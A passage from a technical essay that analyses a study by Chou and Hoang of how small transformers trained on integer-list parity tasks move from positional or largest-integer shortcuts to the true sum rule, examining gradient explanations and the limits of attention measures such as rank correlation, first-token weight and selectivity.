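| Two layers, one head | 83% | 0% | 80% |
| Two layers, two heads | 93% | 0% | 90% |

With an even split between the two kinds of example, the largest model's result is now 90%, compared with 0% in the parity task. The zeros now appear at one third. Chou and Hoang conclude that the results for the two-layer models depend on how far $r$ is from chance, in either direction.

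At $r = 0.15$, the shortcut is wrong on 85% of the training lists, but the first integer is still informative because its remainder is usually not the label. A model that uses only this fact can rule out one answer and pick randomly between the other two, which makes it right about 42% of the time instead of 33%. This strategy couldn't reach 100% on the anti-shortcut set, so the successful models must have used the other integers as well.

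Still, the 93% at $r = 0.15$ is weaker evidence for the sum rule than the 90% at $r = 0.50$. At $r = 0.15$, most of the training lists are anti-shortcut, like the test lists. A model could learn that the label never equals the first integer's remainder and use the rest of the list only to choose between the other two remainders. It would get every shortcut-consistent list wrong but could still pass, because the criterion covers only the anti-shortcut set.

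### The proposed mechanism

Chou and Hoang explain the benefit of imbalance through the gradients, which determine each weight update. Their models minimise cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ when the model gives the true label probability $p$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the true label's score is $-(1-p)$, so its size is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.99 when $p = 0.01$. Once a model has learned the shortcut, examples where the shortcut works therefore have little effect on the weights, while the exceptions have a large effect.

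The size of the imbalance follows from the proportions in the training data. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient over the shortcut-consistent training lists and $g_a$ the average over the anti-shortcut ones. If weight decay is negligible, the weights stop moving when

$$r\,g_c + (1-r)\,g_a = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\lVert g_a\rVert}{\lVert g_c\rVert} = \frac{r}{1-r},$$

provided the model still makes errors and the gradients aren't zero. At $r = 0.9$ the ratio is 9 to 1. A model that knows only the first integer shows the same thing in miniature. Its loss is lowest when it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9, which leaves derivatives of 0.1 on consistent lists and 0.9 on anti-shortcut lists.

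Chou and Hoang treat $r/(1-r)$ as a floor and propose that gradients above it drive the model to reorganise. They computed the gradient separately on each test set. At $r = 0.9$ in the largest-integer task, the gradient on the anti-shortcut set was on average 8.8 times as large as on the other set in one-layer models with one head, and 10.6 times as large in one-layer models with two heads. For two-layer models, the average ratio was 16.8 with two heads and 26.7 with one head, though a few extreme runs raised the one-head mean (the median was 12.1). In balanced data, the ratio was 0.99 for the two-layer, two-head models.

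The equation suggests that the two groups of lists cancel out when each anti-shortcut list has nine times the effect of a consistent one, because there are nine times as many consistent lists. The one-layer models are roughly in this state, as one would expect of models stuck on the shortcut. The anti-shortcut lists have more influence as a group only when the ratio of effects per list is above 9. At 16.8, they have almost twice the influence of the consistent lists.

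It's hard to say whether that surplus causes the change. Chou and Hoang suggest that the model's internal reorganisation further reduces the shortcut-consistent gradient. If so, the high ratio is partly an effect of the change it is supposed to explain.

They give a similar account of why depth helps. In a one-layer model, the shortcut and the sum rule compete for the same weights, and 90% of the training examples fit the shortcut. A second layer leaves room for both. This is an interpretation. All the models have the same width, so the two-layer models also have more weights in total, and the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

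### Large gradients don't guarantee the true rule

The same fading of gradients can also explain why a model never gets past an easy rule. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could just barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was then so small that too little gradient remained to learn from the vertical one. When the points were shifted slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. In Chou and Hoang's setting, by contrast, the shortcut fails on a tenth of the training lists at $r = 0.9$, so the loss can't approach zero until the model learns something else.

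A model can fit the examples its shortcut gets wrong without learning the intended rule. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. Another input always gave the correct label, and 298 more contained only noise. The shortcut input was ten times as large as the correct one, which made it faster to learn. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on a test set where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had kept the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. On new examples where the shortcut was wrong, the model was right about 30% of the time.

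Memorisation can't explain how a transformer gets all 2,048 held-out anti-shortcut lists right, but it could explain some of the failures. It also complicates the gradient measurements, because Chou and Hoang measured the anti-shortcut gradient on held-out lists. If a model has memorised the exceptions in its training data, those exceptions no longer change its weights, but the held-out gradient can still be large.

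In an independent study, *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) found that transformers don't always get past shortcuts, even with more than two layers. Paren trained three-layer transformers on strings of bits divided into blocks, where the parity of a hidden half of each block's bits predicted the label. In one experiment, five short blocks were each right 60% of the time and one longer block was always right. With short blocks of four or six bits and 8,000 training examples, the transformers reached about 99.9% training accuracy but struggled to learn the reliable block once it had ten or more bits. They often did worse when every batch contained new examples, which rules out memorisation, even though examples that the short-block rules couldn't solve kept producing gradients.

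Another of Paren's experiments is more consistent with Chou and Hoang. It had two blocks, one of which was right 85% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples and proportionally longer training, the transformers learned to use the more predictive block in every combination tested. The two experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how difficult the true rule is and how many shortcuts there are. They don't test whether a shortcut makes the true rule easier to learn than it would be in balanced data.

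### Another explanation for the failures at chance

Balanced data may be difficult simply because a model that has learned only part of the parity rule predicts no better than chance. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) explain in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that the parity of $k$ independent, evenly distributed bits is uncorrelated with any function of fewer than $k$ of them. For Chou and Hoang's lists at $r = 0.5$, knowing whether four of the five integers are odd or even does not help predict the parity of the sum. Gradient descent therefore has little to guide it until the model has learned the whole rule.

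Selecting lists so that $r = 0.9$ changes this. If odd is $+1$ and even is $-1$, the correlation between the label and the first integer's parity is $2r - 1 = 0.8$. None of the other four integers is informative on its own. The model can learn the first integer's contribution from that correlation, which leaves it a four-integer parity to find instead of a five-integer one. This advantage depends on the size of the correlation but not its sign, which is also a reason to expect the distance of $r$ from chance (0.5) to matter.

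This explanation doesn't require the exceptions to dominate the gradient, though the two mechanisms could operate together. Some related evidence comes from theory. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a two-layer fully connected network can learn parities efficiently if it trains first on biased bits and then on balanced ones. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, show that a random shift in the inputs lets such a network learn any rule that depends on a few bits, with a number of examples proportional to the square of the input length. Neither result covers transformers. Both also concern inputs whose individual bits are biased, whereas Chou and Hoang's selection leaves each integer's parity balanced but makes the sum of the last four integers even too often.

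Balanced data is sometimes enough. Chou and Hoang repeated the largest-integer parity task with integers from 0 to 10, using 10 seeds per configuration, and all ten two-layer, two-head models generalised at $r = 0.5$. The 0% result with integers up to 19 may therefore be due to difficulty or training time. Training time clearly mattered in Paren's experiment on a single 18-bit block with 80,000 examples, where a transformer was still at chance after 10,000 training steps but was perfect on both training and test data after 100,000.

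### From the largest integer to the first

The gradient measurements come from the largest-integer parity task. For the first-integer task, Chou and Hoang measured attention and the effect of zeroing it. In the two-layer, two-head models trained at $r = 0.9$, attention to the first position had fallen from its peak by the time the models generalised, much as it did with the largest integer. This similarity doesn't show what caused the fall, so applying the gradient explanation to the first-integer shortcut is an inference. The two-layer, two-head models also had the same success rates on both tasks at the extremes, 0% at $r = 0.5$ and 77% at $r = 0.9$. At $r = 0.7$, the rates were 67% for the first integer and 43% for the largest. One-layer, one-head models trained on balanced data generalised in 1 of 30 runs when the first integer was the shortcut and in 10 of 30 when the largest was.

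The circuit analysis of the largest-integer task also leaves part of the pathway unexplained. Chou and Hoang looked for robust heads, which help on both kinds of list. They counted a head as robust if zeroing its output lowered accuracy on both test sets and it passed a test in which they copied its activations between the two kinds of input. At $r = 0.9$, the first robust head appeared at epoch 960 on average in two-layer models with two heads per layer and at epoch 3,226 in those with one. They suggest that one head implements the shortcut, so the other can respond to the exceptions. But a robust head is not sufficient for generalisation, because robust heads also appeared in 23 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models trained at $r = 0.5$, and none of those generalised.

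Depth doesn't help on every task either. When the task was to give the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut used the largest integer, one-layer models with one head generalised in 50% of runs at $r = 0.50$. No two-layer configuration exceeded 27% at any ratio. The reversal persisted with stronger weight decay, and Chou and Hoang say they can't explain it. The dip at chance appears in all four main tasks for two-layer, two-head models, so the evidence for the ratio's effect is broader than the evidence for depth's.

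No experiment intervened on the proposed cause, large anti-shortcut gradients. Zeroing a trained head shows whether the model depends on it, but not whether those gradients created it. One could test the mechanism by keeping $r$ at 0.9 and reducing the weight of the anti-shortcut lists in the loss once the model has learned the shortcut. If the gradients drive the change, fewer seeds should then generalise. Chou and Hoang didn't run any reweighting or subsampling experiments, so their results also can't show whether imbalanced data works better than the usual methods for correcting the imbalance.

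## Why does a measure of magnitude miss a positional shortcut?

Chou and Hoang used a different measure for each of their two kinds of shortcut. For models that could answer from the largest integer, they measured how closely a head's attention scores follow the size of the integers. For models that could answer from the first integer, they measured the attention weight on position 0, because a head can put all its weight there without ranking anything by size. The size-based measure can take almost any value on such a head, depending on differences between scores that hardly affect where the head attends.

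### The magnitude-rank correlation

"Magnitude" here means the size of the integers, so 18 has a larger magnitude than 7. The word has other meanings in work on attention. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compares its way of removing attention heads with "magnitude-based" methods, which rely on the size of a network's weights. Others use the word for the length of a token's internal vector. Chou and Hoang suggest that a model may encode an integer's size in the length of its embedding, but their measure doesn't depend on this.

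The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, between a head's query-key scores and the integers it scores. To compute it for one list, rank the five scores from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), and rank the five integers by size in the same way. Equal values share the average of their ranks. If $S_j$ is the score rank at place $j$ in the list and $M_j$ is the size rank, both have a mean of 3, and

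$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (S_j-3)(M_j-3)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (S_j-3)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (M_j-3)^2}} .$$

The value is 1 if the scores rise with every increase in size and −1 if they fall with every increase. When neither ranking has ties, the formula simplifies to $1 - \tfrac{1}{20}\sum_j (S_j-M_j)^2$.

This measure suits a head that attends to the largest integer. Suppose the head's score for an integer depends only on that integer. To attend mostly to the largest one in every list, the head must score 18 above 12, because in some lists 18 is the largest integer and 12 is the second largest. The same argument applies to every pair, so the scores must increase from 0 to 19, and $\rho$ is 1 on any list of five different integers.

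Trained models do learn this solution. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer models, each with one head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The researchers split the attention score into a part that depends on the integer at the attended position and a part that depends on the position itself. The first part was nearly the same whichever integer was at the querying position, and it rose by an average of 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the attended integer. A single ranking of the integers therefore almost fully describes where these heads attend. The position part averaged only 0.31, and the models were still 99.9% accurate when the researchers set it to zero.

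Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a rise of 1.24 in a score multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. In the list 7, 18, 3, 12, 5, a head with this slope would give 18 more than 99.9% of its weight. If 13 replaced 18, it would be only one more than 12 and would get 77%. $\rho$ is 1 in both cases, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

$\rho$ would still be 1 if the slope were 0.01. The scores in the original list would then run from 0.03 to 0.18, and 18 would get 22% of the weight on the integers, barely more than the 20% it would get from a head whose scores did not depend on size. So a high $\rho$ shows that a head's scores increase with size, but not that the head picks out the largest integer.

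Chou and Hoang's second measure, max-token attention or $p_{\max}$, does depend on how concentrated the attention is. It is the attention weight on whichever position holds the largest integer. They exclude START and END, which the model represents as the two numbers above the integer range, because START would otherwise count as the largest number in every list. In the one-layer, one-head models trained on the largest-integer parity task at $r = 0.9$, $p_{\max}$ averaged 0.987 at the end of training, so these heads did concentrate on the largest integer. At $r = 0.5$, it averaged 0.114.

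### What happens with a positional head

The head in the worked parity example gave the first integer a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0. Among the five integers, the first has score rank 5, and the other four share rank 2.5. In the list 7, 18, 3, 12, 5, the first integer has the middle size rank, 3, so $\rho$ is 0. But the head still puts about 90% of its weight on that integer.

Moving the integers around changes $\rho$ without changing the weights. If $M_1$ is the size rank of the first integer, the deviations of the other four size ranks from 3 add up to $-(M_1-3)$, so

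$$\rho = \frac{2(M_1-3) + 0.5(M_1-3)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.354\,(M_1-3).$$

When the first integer is the largest, $\rho$ is about 0.71, and when it is the smallest, $\rho$ is about −0.71. In randomly ordered lists, the first integer is equally likely to have any size rank, so the average $\rho$ is 0.

This example is artificial because the four low scores are exactly tied. In a trained model they will nearly always differ slightly, and $\rho$ counts those slight differences as much as the large gap between the first integer and the rest. Suppose the head adds 0.01 times the integer to each score, so the scores for 7, 18, 3, 12, 5 become 4.07, 0.18, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.05. The first integer still gets 90% of the weight, but $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.7. If the head subtracts the same amounts instead, $\rho$ falls to −0.7, but the weight stays at 90%.

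| Size of the first integer | Other scores tied | Other scores rise slightly with size | Other scores fall slightly with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Second largest | 0.35 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Second smallest | −0.35 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Smallest | −0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| Average over random orders | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

All fifteen values above the bottom row describe heads that attend to the first integer about equally strongly. A reader could easily mistake an average of 0.6 for a moderately strong preference for large integers, although size has almost no influence on these heads' attention.

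If position alone determines the order of all five scores, the average over random lists is again 0, but individual lists vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When its scores have no ties, such a head reaches 0.9 or more by chance on about 4% of lists of different integers. Taking the highest value among several heads makes such accidents more likely, so one should average each head over many lists before looking for the highest. Chou and Hoang's reported peak is the highest value across heads and checkpoints, so the number of lists used for each value matters.

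A $\rho$ near 0 isn't evidence of a positional rule either. $\rho$ also averages about 0 for a head that spreads its attention almost evenly, with small random differences between its scores, and for an untrained head whose scores are unrelated to size.

Ties can also lower $\rho$ for a head that does follow size. In a two-layer model, the first layer could compare the integers and mark the largest, and a head in the second layer could give that one a high score and the rest equal scores. The head's $\rho$ would be 0.71 on every list, even though it would always find the largest integer.

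Gross and colleagues' split compares size and position more directly. In their models, the token part of the score differs by about 78 between the integers 0 and 63, compared with an average of 0.31 for the position part. In the positional head from the parity example, the token part is flat and the position part accounts for the whole gap of 4. The split is easy to compute for the first layer of a model with learned position embeddings, but harder in later layers, where each position's vector already mixes information from several tokens.

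### First-token weight

Chou and Hoang's indicator for the first-integer task is the first-token weight, $p_0$, the attention weight that a model puts on position 0. If START occupies that position, $p_0$ measures attention to START rather than to the first integer. In the arithmetic below, we assume that $p_0$ is measured at the first integer's position.

A head that always attends to the first integer has a $p_0$ of 1, whatever the sizes of the integers. A head that always attends to the largest integer has a $p_0$ of 1 when the largest comes first and 0 otherwise, so its average $p_0$ in random lists of five is 0.2. Its $\rho$ is near 1 if its scores rise with size. A purely positional head has an average $p_{\max}$ of 0.2 on the same lists.

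Printing one attention weight is simple, but a model produces many of them. In Chou and Hoang's largest parity models, four heads each assign weights from seven querying positions on every list, if the input is START, five integers and END. For layer $l$, head $h$ and querying position $i$, an average over $N$ lists is

$$p_0^{(l,h)}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a^{(l,h)}_{i0}(x_n),$$

where $a_{i0}$ is the weight from position $i$ to position 0 and $x_n$ is the $n$-th list. To turn this into one number per model, a researcher has to choose $i$, the lists, and how to combine the heads. Chou and Hoang's methods appendix sets out these choices for $p_{\max}$ but has no entry for $p_0$. For $p_{\max}$, they use the weights from the final position and average over all heads and layers, with one fixed list for each of the two test sets.

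**The querying position.** For a model that answers at END, attention from END is the natural choice because the other positions can affect the answer only if a later layer reads from them. Studies of language models often average over all querying positions. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, do this, and count a head as having an attention sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. The average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1 under a causal mask because it can't see anything else. The second token sees two tokens, the third sees three, and so on. On seven tokens, a head that attends evenly to everything it can see therefore averages

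$$\frac{1}{7}\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac17\Big) \approx 0.37 .$$

This head would pass the 0.3 threshold without any preference for the first token. On 64 tokens, the length Gu and colleagues used for their comparisons, its average would be only 0.07. They chose the threshold by experiment, say there is no principled way to find the best one, and advise keeping the length fixed when comparing models.

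The querying position can matter in longer inputs too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) classified heads in a language model with 124 million parameters by the attention they paid from the last of 256 positions, then repeated the classification from four earlier positions. Of the 14 heads that attended mainly to their own position, 11 kept that label at every position tested, and 7 of the 9 heads that attended mainly to the previous token kept theirs. Xu estimates that about 20% of labels based on a single querying position are noise.

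Averaging attention weights across heads can hide a single strong head. If one of four heads puts a weight of 1 on the first integer and the other three put none there, the average is 0.25, the same as if each head put a weight of 0.25 there. The maximum separates the two cases, since it is 1 in the first model and 0.25 in the second. Gu and colleagues' method, which counts the heads above a threshold, would separate them too. Sok and colleagues average within each layer, which shows which layer attends to the first token but can still hide a single strong head.

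Max-token attention has the same ambiguity. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head models at $r = 0.9$, $p_{\max}$ ended at an average of 0.224 in the runs that generalised and 0.623 in the others. Across the four heads, an average of 0.623 is a total weight of about 2.5, so at least three heads must have attended to the largest integer to some extent. An average of 0.224 is a total of about 0.9, which could come from one head attending almost entirely to the largest integer or from all four attending to it only a little more than to other tokens. The lower average shows that these models paid less attention to the largest integer overall, but not that every head had stopped following it.

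In the first-integer task, the same kind of model reached a $p_0$ of 0.671 on average at its peak. With $p_0$ taken as the maximum over heads, one strongly positional head is enough to produce this value, whereas an average would again require at least three of the four heads to put some weight on position 0.

A single list isn't enough to distinguish position from size. If the test list is 18, 7, 3, 12, 5, a head that attends to the first integer and a head that attends to the largest both put their weight on 18, so both have high $p_0$ and high $p_{\max}$. If the list is 7, 18, 3, 12, 5, the first head attends to 7 and the second to 18. Chou and Hoang use the same lists for every model, which makes their comparisons between models fair, and $p_{\max}$ varied little between the trained one-layer, one-head models at $r = 0.9$. But this consistency doesn't show how a model behaves on other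 lists. A better test would average over many lists, with the largest integer equally often in each place, and report the spread as well as the mean. The weight on the first integer should hardly vary for a positional head, but for a head that attends to the largest integer, it should be high on about a fifth of the lists and low on the rest.

### Comparison with uniform attention

An attention weight of 0.2 is high in a long text but ordinary in a short list. The simplest baseline is uniform attention, which gives every visible token the same weight. Seven tokens are visible from END (START, five integers and END itself), so each gets 1/7, or about 0.14. If the calculation covers only the integers, each gets 1/5, or 0.2.

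Using the 1/5 baseline means dividing the weight on the first integer by the total weight on all five, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a head puts 0.6 on START, 0.1 on END, 0.2 on the first integer and 0.025 on each of the other four. The first integer's 0.2 is only slightly above the uniform baseline of 1/7. But its share of the weight on integers is 0.2/0.3, or 67%, more than three times the baseline of 1/5. Reporting both figures shows that the head puts much more weight on the first integer than on the others, but that most of what it passes on comes from START.

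Uniform attention is too low a baseline when a study reports the maximum over several heads, because some head will usually be a little above 1/7 by chance, and the maximum selects that head. A fairer comparison would take the same maximum in untrained models.

Selectivity expresses a weight as a multiple of a uniform baseline. Xu defines it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)},$$

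where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. For attention to the first token, $k$ is 1. Xu assigns a head to the first-token class if this is its highest selectivity among six attention patterns and is at least 30. With 256 tokens, the threshold corresponds to an attention weight of 30/255, or 0.12.

On seven tokens the baseline is 1/6, so a head with all of its weight on the first token has a selectivity of 6, and no head can reach the threshold of 30, however strongly it follows position. With one target position, an input needs at least 31 tokens to reach that threshold. Keeping the equivalent weight of 0.12 as the threshold wouldn't make sense either, because a uniform head already exceeds it on seven tokens.

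The ceiling disappears if the denominator is the head's actual average attention to the other positions. Xu appears to have used such a ratio in places, since one reported selectivity of 27,776 is far above the 255 that the formula allows for 256 tokens. On seven tokens, a head with weight $w$ on its target gives each of the other six positions an average of $(1-w)/6$, so this ratio is

$$\frac{6w}{1-w} .$$

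This ratio reaches 30 when $w$ is 5/6, or about 0.83. The positional head from the parity example, with a weight of 0.901, has a selectivity of 5.4 with the fixed baseline and about 55 with this ratio. The ratio also grows very quickly as the remaining weight approaches zero. Raising $w$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it from 594 to 5,994, although the head's output barely changes. For short lists, the weight itself, shown alongside its uniform baseline, is easier to interpret than either selectivity measure.

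### Rules that use other positions

$p_0$ works only for rules that use position 0. For other positional rules, we need to measure the weight on every position that the suspected rule uses. *InfoFlow* (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer with learned position embeddings to output the sum of the first three input vectors. Whatever the inputs were, the output position came to attend to each of those three positions with a weight of 1/3 and to the rest with a weight of 0. The weight on the first position alone would suggest a fairly weak preference, but the weights on the three positions add up to 1, so the head's attention is entirely positional. This attention pattern isn't a shortcut, because it correctly solves the task.

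The position to measure can also change with the length of the input. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, it is the middle position, which is 5 in a sequence of nine tokens and 7 in a sequence of thirteen. Their one-layer models can also read the middle token from the position after it, so the measure should include the attention weight there too.

These weights are informative only on sequences where the first trigger has been moved, so that an induction head would attend to a different position. Sequence length also matters, because some of these models copied from a fixed position instead of the middle. For a model trained on filler lengths 3 to 8, both rules use position 5 in a nine-token sequence, so the weights can't tell them apart. In a thirteen-token sequence, weight on positions 7 and 8 would be evidence for the middle-token rule, and weight on positions 5 and 6 for the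 fixed-position rule, provided the answer is at neither pair.

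## How do these measures change during training?

A model can pick up a shortcut early in training and drop it later, and a measurement taken only at the end would miss both. Chou and Hoang therefore computed their measures at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. They have the most complete record for the largest-integer parity task.

### How closely the scores follow size

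In that task, the highest $\rho$ of any head at any checkpoint was nearly the same in one-layer models that never learned the sum rule as in two-layer models, most of which did.

| Model | Highest $\rho$ | $\rho$ at the last checkpoint | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head, $r = 0.9$ | 0.987 | 0.971 | 0 of 30 |
| Two layers, two heads, $r = 0.5$ | 0.295 | 0.217 | 0 of 30 |
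| Two layers, two heads, $r = 0.9$ | 0.979 | 0.682 | 23 of 30 |

At $r = 0.9$, models of both depths learned to score the integers almost exactly in order of size. After that, $\rho$ stayed near its peak in the one-layer models but dropped in the two-layer models. A high $\rho$ partway through training therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will stop relying on the shortcut. In the balanced models, $\rho$ stayed low throughout, as expected when the largest integer's parity does not help predict the label.

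The drop to 0.682 may reflect how the heads were combined. A one-layer, one-head model has a single $\rho$ at each checkpoint, but a two-layer, two-head model has four, and Chou and Hoang state how they combine them only for the peak. If the last value is an average over heads, it could be lower than the peak even if the best head never changed. This explanation is less likely because the balanced models also have four heads, and their value fell only from 0.295 to 0.217. Still, a $\rho$ of 0.682 doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped attending to the largest integer, because a head can find that integer every time with a $\rho$ of only 0.71. The attention weight on the largest integer is better evidence, and it ended much lower in the runs that generalised than in the others.

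### Parity in the OV circuit

$\rho$ describes only the QK circuit. For the OV circuit, Chou and Hoang measure how strongly a head's output depends on whether an integer is odd or even. They first train a probe to find a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates odd integers from even ones. They then measure how far the head's output for each of the 20 integers points in that direction, and compute the rank correlation between these 20 values and the integers' parities.

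The outputs have ranks from 1 to 20, but parity has only two values, so the ten even integers share rank 5.5 and the ten odd ones share rank 15.5. Even if every odd integer has a higher output than every even one, the two sets of ranks can't match exactly. The squared deviations from the mean rank add up to 665 for the outputs and 500 for the parities, and the products of the deviations add up to 500, so the highest possible value is

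$$\frac{500}{\sqrt{665 \times 500}} \approx 0.867 .$$

If one odd and one even integer at the boundary are swapped, the value drops to 0.850. In the two-layer, two-head models at $r = 0.9$, the average rose from 0.800 at the checkpoint with the highest $\rho$ to 0.864 at generalisation, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the output must have separated odd from even perfectly in most of these runs. In the one-layer models stuck on the shortcut, the average fell from 0.741 to 0.628 by the end of training.

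High OV parity, which Chou and Hoang treat as a sign of the sum rule, is also needed for the shortcut, because the shortcut's answer is a parity too. The positional head in the worked parity example separates parity perfectly, with outputs of +1 for odd integers and −1 for even ones, yet it gives the shortcut's answer. OV parity shows that a head passes on parity, but the QK circuit determines which integers' parity that is.

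OV parity may have been lower in the models that kept the shortcut because the largest of five integers is rarely small. In random lists it is below 10 only once in 32, so a model that relies on it has little need to learn the parity of the integers from 0 to 9. Suppose a head's outputs put the odd and even integers from 10 to 19 at opposite extremes and the smaller integers between them in random order. The correlation would then average 0.65, close to the 0.628 of the one-layer models. The sum rule, however, requires the parity of all 20 integers. This explanation wouldn't apply to the first-integer task, where the first integer is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the shortcut also requires all their parities.

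### When robust heads appear

The measures so far describe a head's weights and scores, but whether a head counts as "robust" depends on how it affects accuracy. Zeroing a robust head lowers accuracy on both test sets, and copying its activations between the two kinds of list transfers performance in both directions. To determine when the first robust head appears, Chou and Hoang also score how well performance transfers and require an average above 0.5 across the two directions.

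In the two-layer models at $r = 0.9$, all 30 runs with two heads per layer developed a robust head, as did 27 of the 30 runs with one head per layer. The first robust head appeared at epoch 960 on average with two heads per layer (standard deviation 1,331) and at epoch 3,226 with one (standard deviation 3,605). Both standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a few very late runs probably raise both averages. The difference between the averages is still about three times its standard error.

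The number of heads accounts for some of this difference. The date marks when the first head in a model becomes robust, and a model with four heads has more chances of an early one than a model with two. If heads became robust independently and at a constant rate, doubling their number would halve the average wait. The actual wait was 3.4 times shorter, so the division of labour between heads that Chou and Hoang propose may also contribute.

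The criterion also depends on the model's accuracy. While a model follows the shortcut, its accuracy on the anti-shortcut set is near zero, so zeroing a head can hardly lower it and almost no head can qualify. Once the model gets every anti-shortcut list right, zeroing a head can't raise its accuracy on that set, so any head that affects that accuracy passes that part of the test. In two-layer models, Chou and Hoang found that 96% to 100% of heads were robust at generalisation, and they suggest that models generalise once enough of the network has reorganised. However, part of that high share follows from the definition. By the last checkpoint, the share had fallen to between 63% and 67% because some runs had gone back towards the shortcut.

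Chou and Hoang also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients on the two test sets, which is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the two-layer, two-head models at $r = 0.9$, the average cosine at the end of training was 0.097 in the runs that generalised and −0.649 in the others. At $r = 0.5$ the gradients had also stopped opposing each other by the end, with an average cosine of 0.122, but none of those runs generalised. Neither the end of this conflict nor a robust head is therefore sufficient for generalisation.

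### The first-token weight

In the first-integer task, the relevant measure is $p_0$. Chou and Hoang report that in the two-layer, two-head models at $r = 0.9$, it peaked at 0.671 on average (standard deviation 0.267) and was 0.307 (standard deviation 0.353) when the models generalised. They interpret this as the same sequence as in the largest-integer task, where a shortcut forms and then gives way.

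The peak is certainly high compared with that of the balanced models of the same size, where the first integer's parity was useless for predicting the label. Their $p_0$ peaked at 0.152, about what uniform attention over seven tokens would produce. The fall is harder to judge, because the peak is a maximum over checkpoints. A run's value at generalisation can't be higher than its own peak, so $p_0$ will appear to fall even if it only fluctuates. Suppose it varied randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten independent readings would average 0.65, so the apparent fall would average 0.15. Chance alone would produce the whole reported fall of 0.364 only if the standard deviation within a run were about 0.24. That is a lot of random movement, so chance probably accounts for only part of the fall. It would be fairer to measure the fall from $p_0$ at the epoch when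 the model first masters the shortcut-consistent lists.

The two averages also cover different runs. Only the 23 runs that generalised have a value at generalisation, whereas the average peak seems to include all 30. The balanced one-layer, one-head models suggest this, because their average peak is 0.015, but the only run that succeeded had a value of 0.025 at generalisation, and a run's value can't exceed its own peak. Even in the least favourable case for Chou and Hoang's interpretation, where all seven unsuccessful runs peaked at 1, the 23 successful runs would have peaked at 0.571 on average and then fallen by an average of 0.264.

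The average $p_0$ fell, but $p_0$ may not have fallen in every successful run. If 13 of the 23 runs had a $p_0$ of 0 at generalisation and the other ten had about 0.7, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly those reported. Those ten models would then have learned the sum rule with $p_0$ as high as its average peak. The change in $p_0$ within each run would show whether this happened, but Chou and Hoang report only averages.

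$p_0$ also doesn't need to fall to zero in a successful model, since the sum still depends on the first integer. A head that divides its attention evenly among the five integers gives each a weight of 0.2. $p_0$ doesn't measure whether the other four integers have gained influence, which is what matters.

Chou and Hoang mention the fall in $p_0$ together with an OV parity of 0.813, but the OV parity comes from the last checkpoint. Models can relapse after they generalise, so the two figures may describe the same run in different states. The mean OV parity is close to the maximum but the standard deviation is 0.317, so a few runs must have ended with very low values.

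### An earlier record of attention to the first symbol

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) plotted the attention weight on the first position at each epoch for models learning to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. The first symbol always gives the right answer in this task, so relying on its position isn't a shortcut. The models had two layers and no causal mask, and they answered from a marker placed in front of the string.

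Chiang and Cholak trained models on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them all on strings of 1,000. They summed the attention weight on the first symbol over the layers and averaged the total over the test strings and 20 runs. Models trained on shorter strings put less weight on the first symbol. Those trained at length 10 were hardly better than guessing.

The softmax formula explains why. Suppose a head's score for the first symbol is higher than its score for every other token by a fixed amount $c$. With $n$ tokens, including the marker, the weight on the first symbol is

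$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + n - 1} .$$

The head in the worked parity example had an advantage of $c = 4$, which gave the first integer about 90% of the weight among seven tokens. The same advantage gives it much less weight in longer inputs.

| Tokens | Weight with an advantage of 4 | Weight with an advantage of $\ln n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 101 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1,001 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

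The OV circuit determines whether the lower weight causes errors. Chiang and Cholak consider a one-layer model in which each 1 contributes $+\tfrac12$ and each 0 contributes $-\tfrac12$, regardless of position. The first symbol then has $e^c$ times the weight of any other token, so the others can together outweigh it only when there are more than $e^c$ of them. With $c = 4$, this requires at least 56 tokens.

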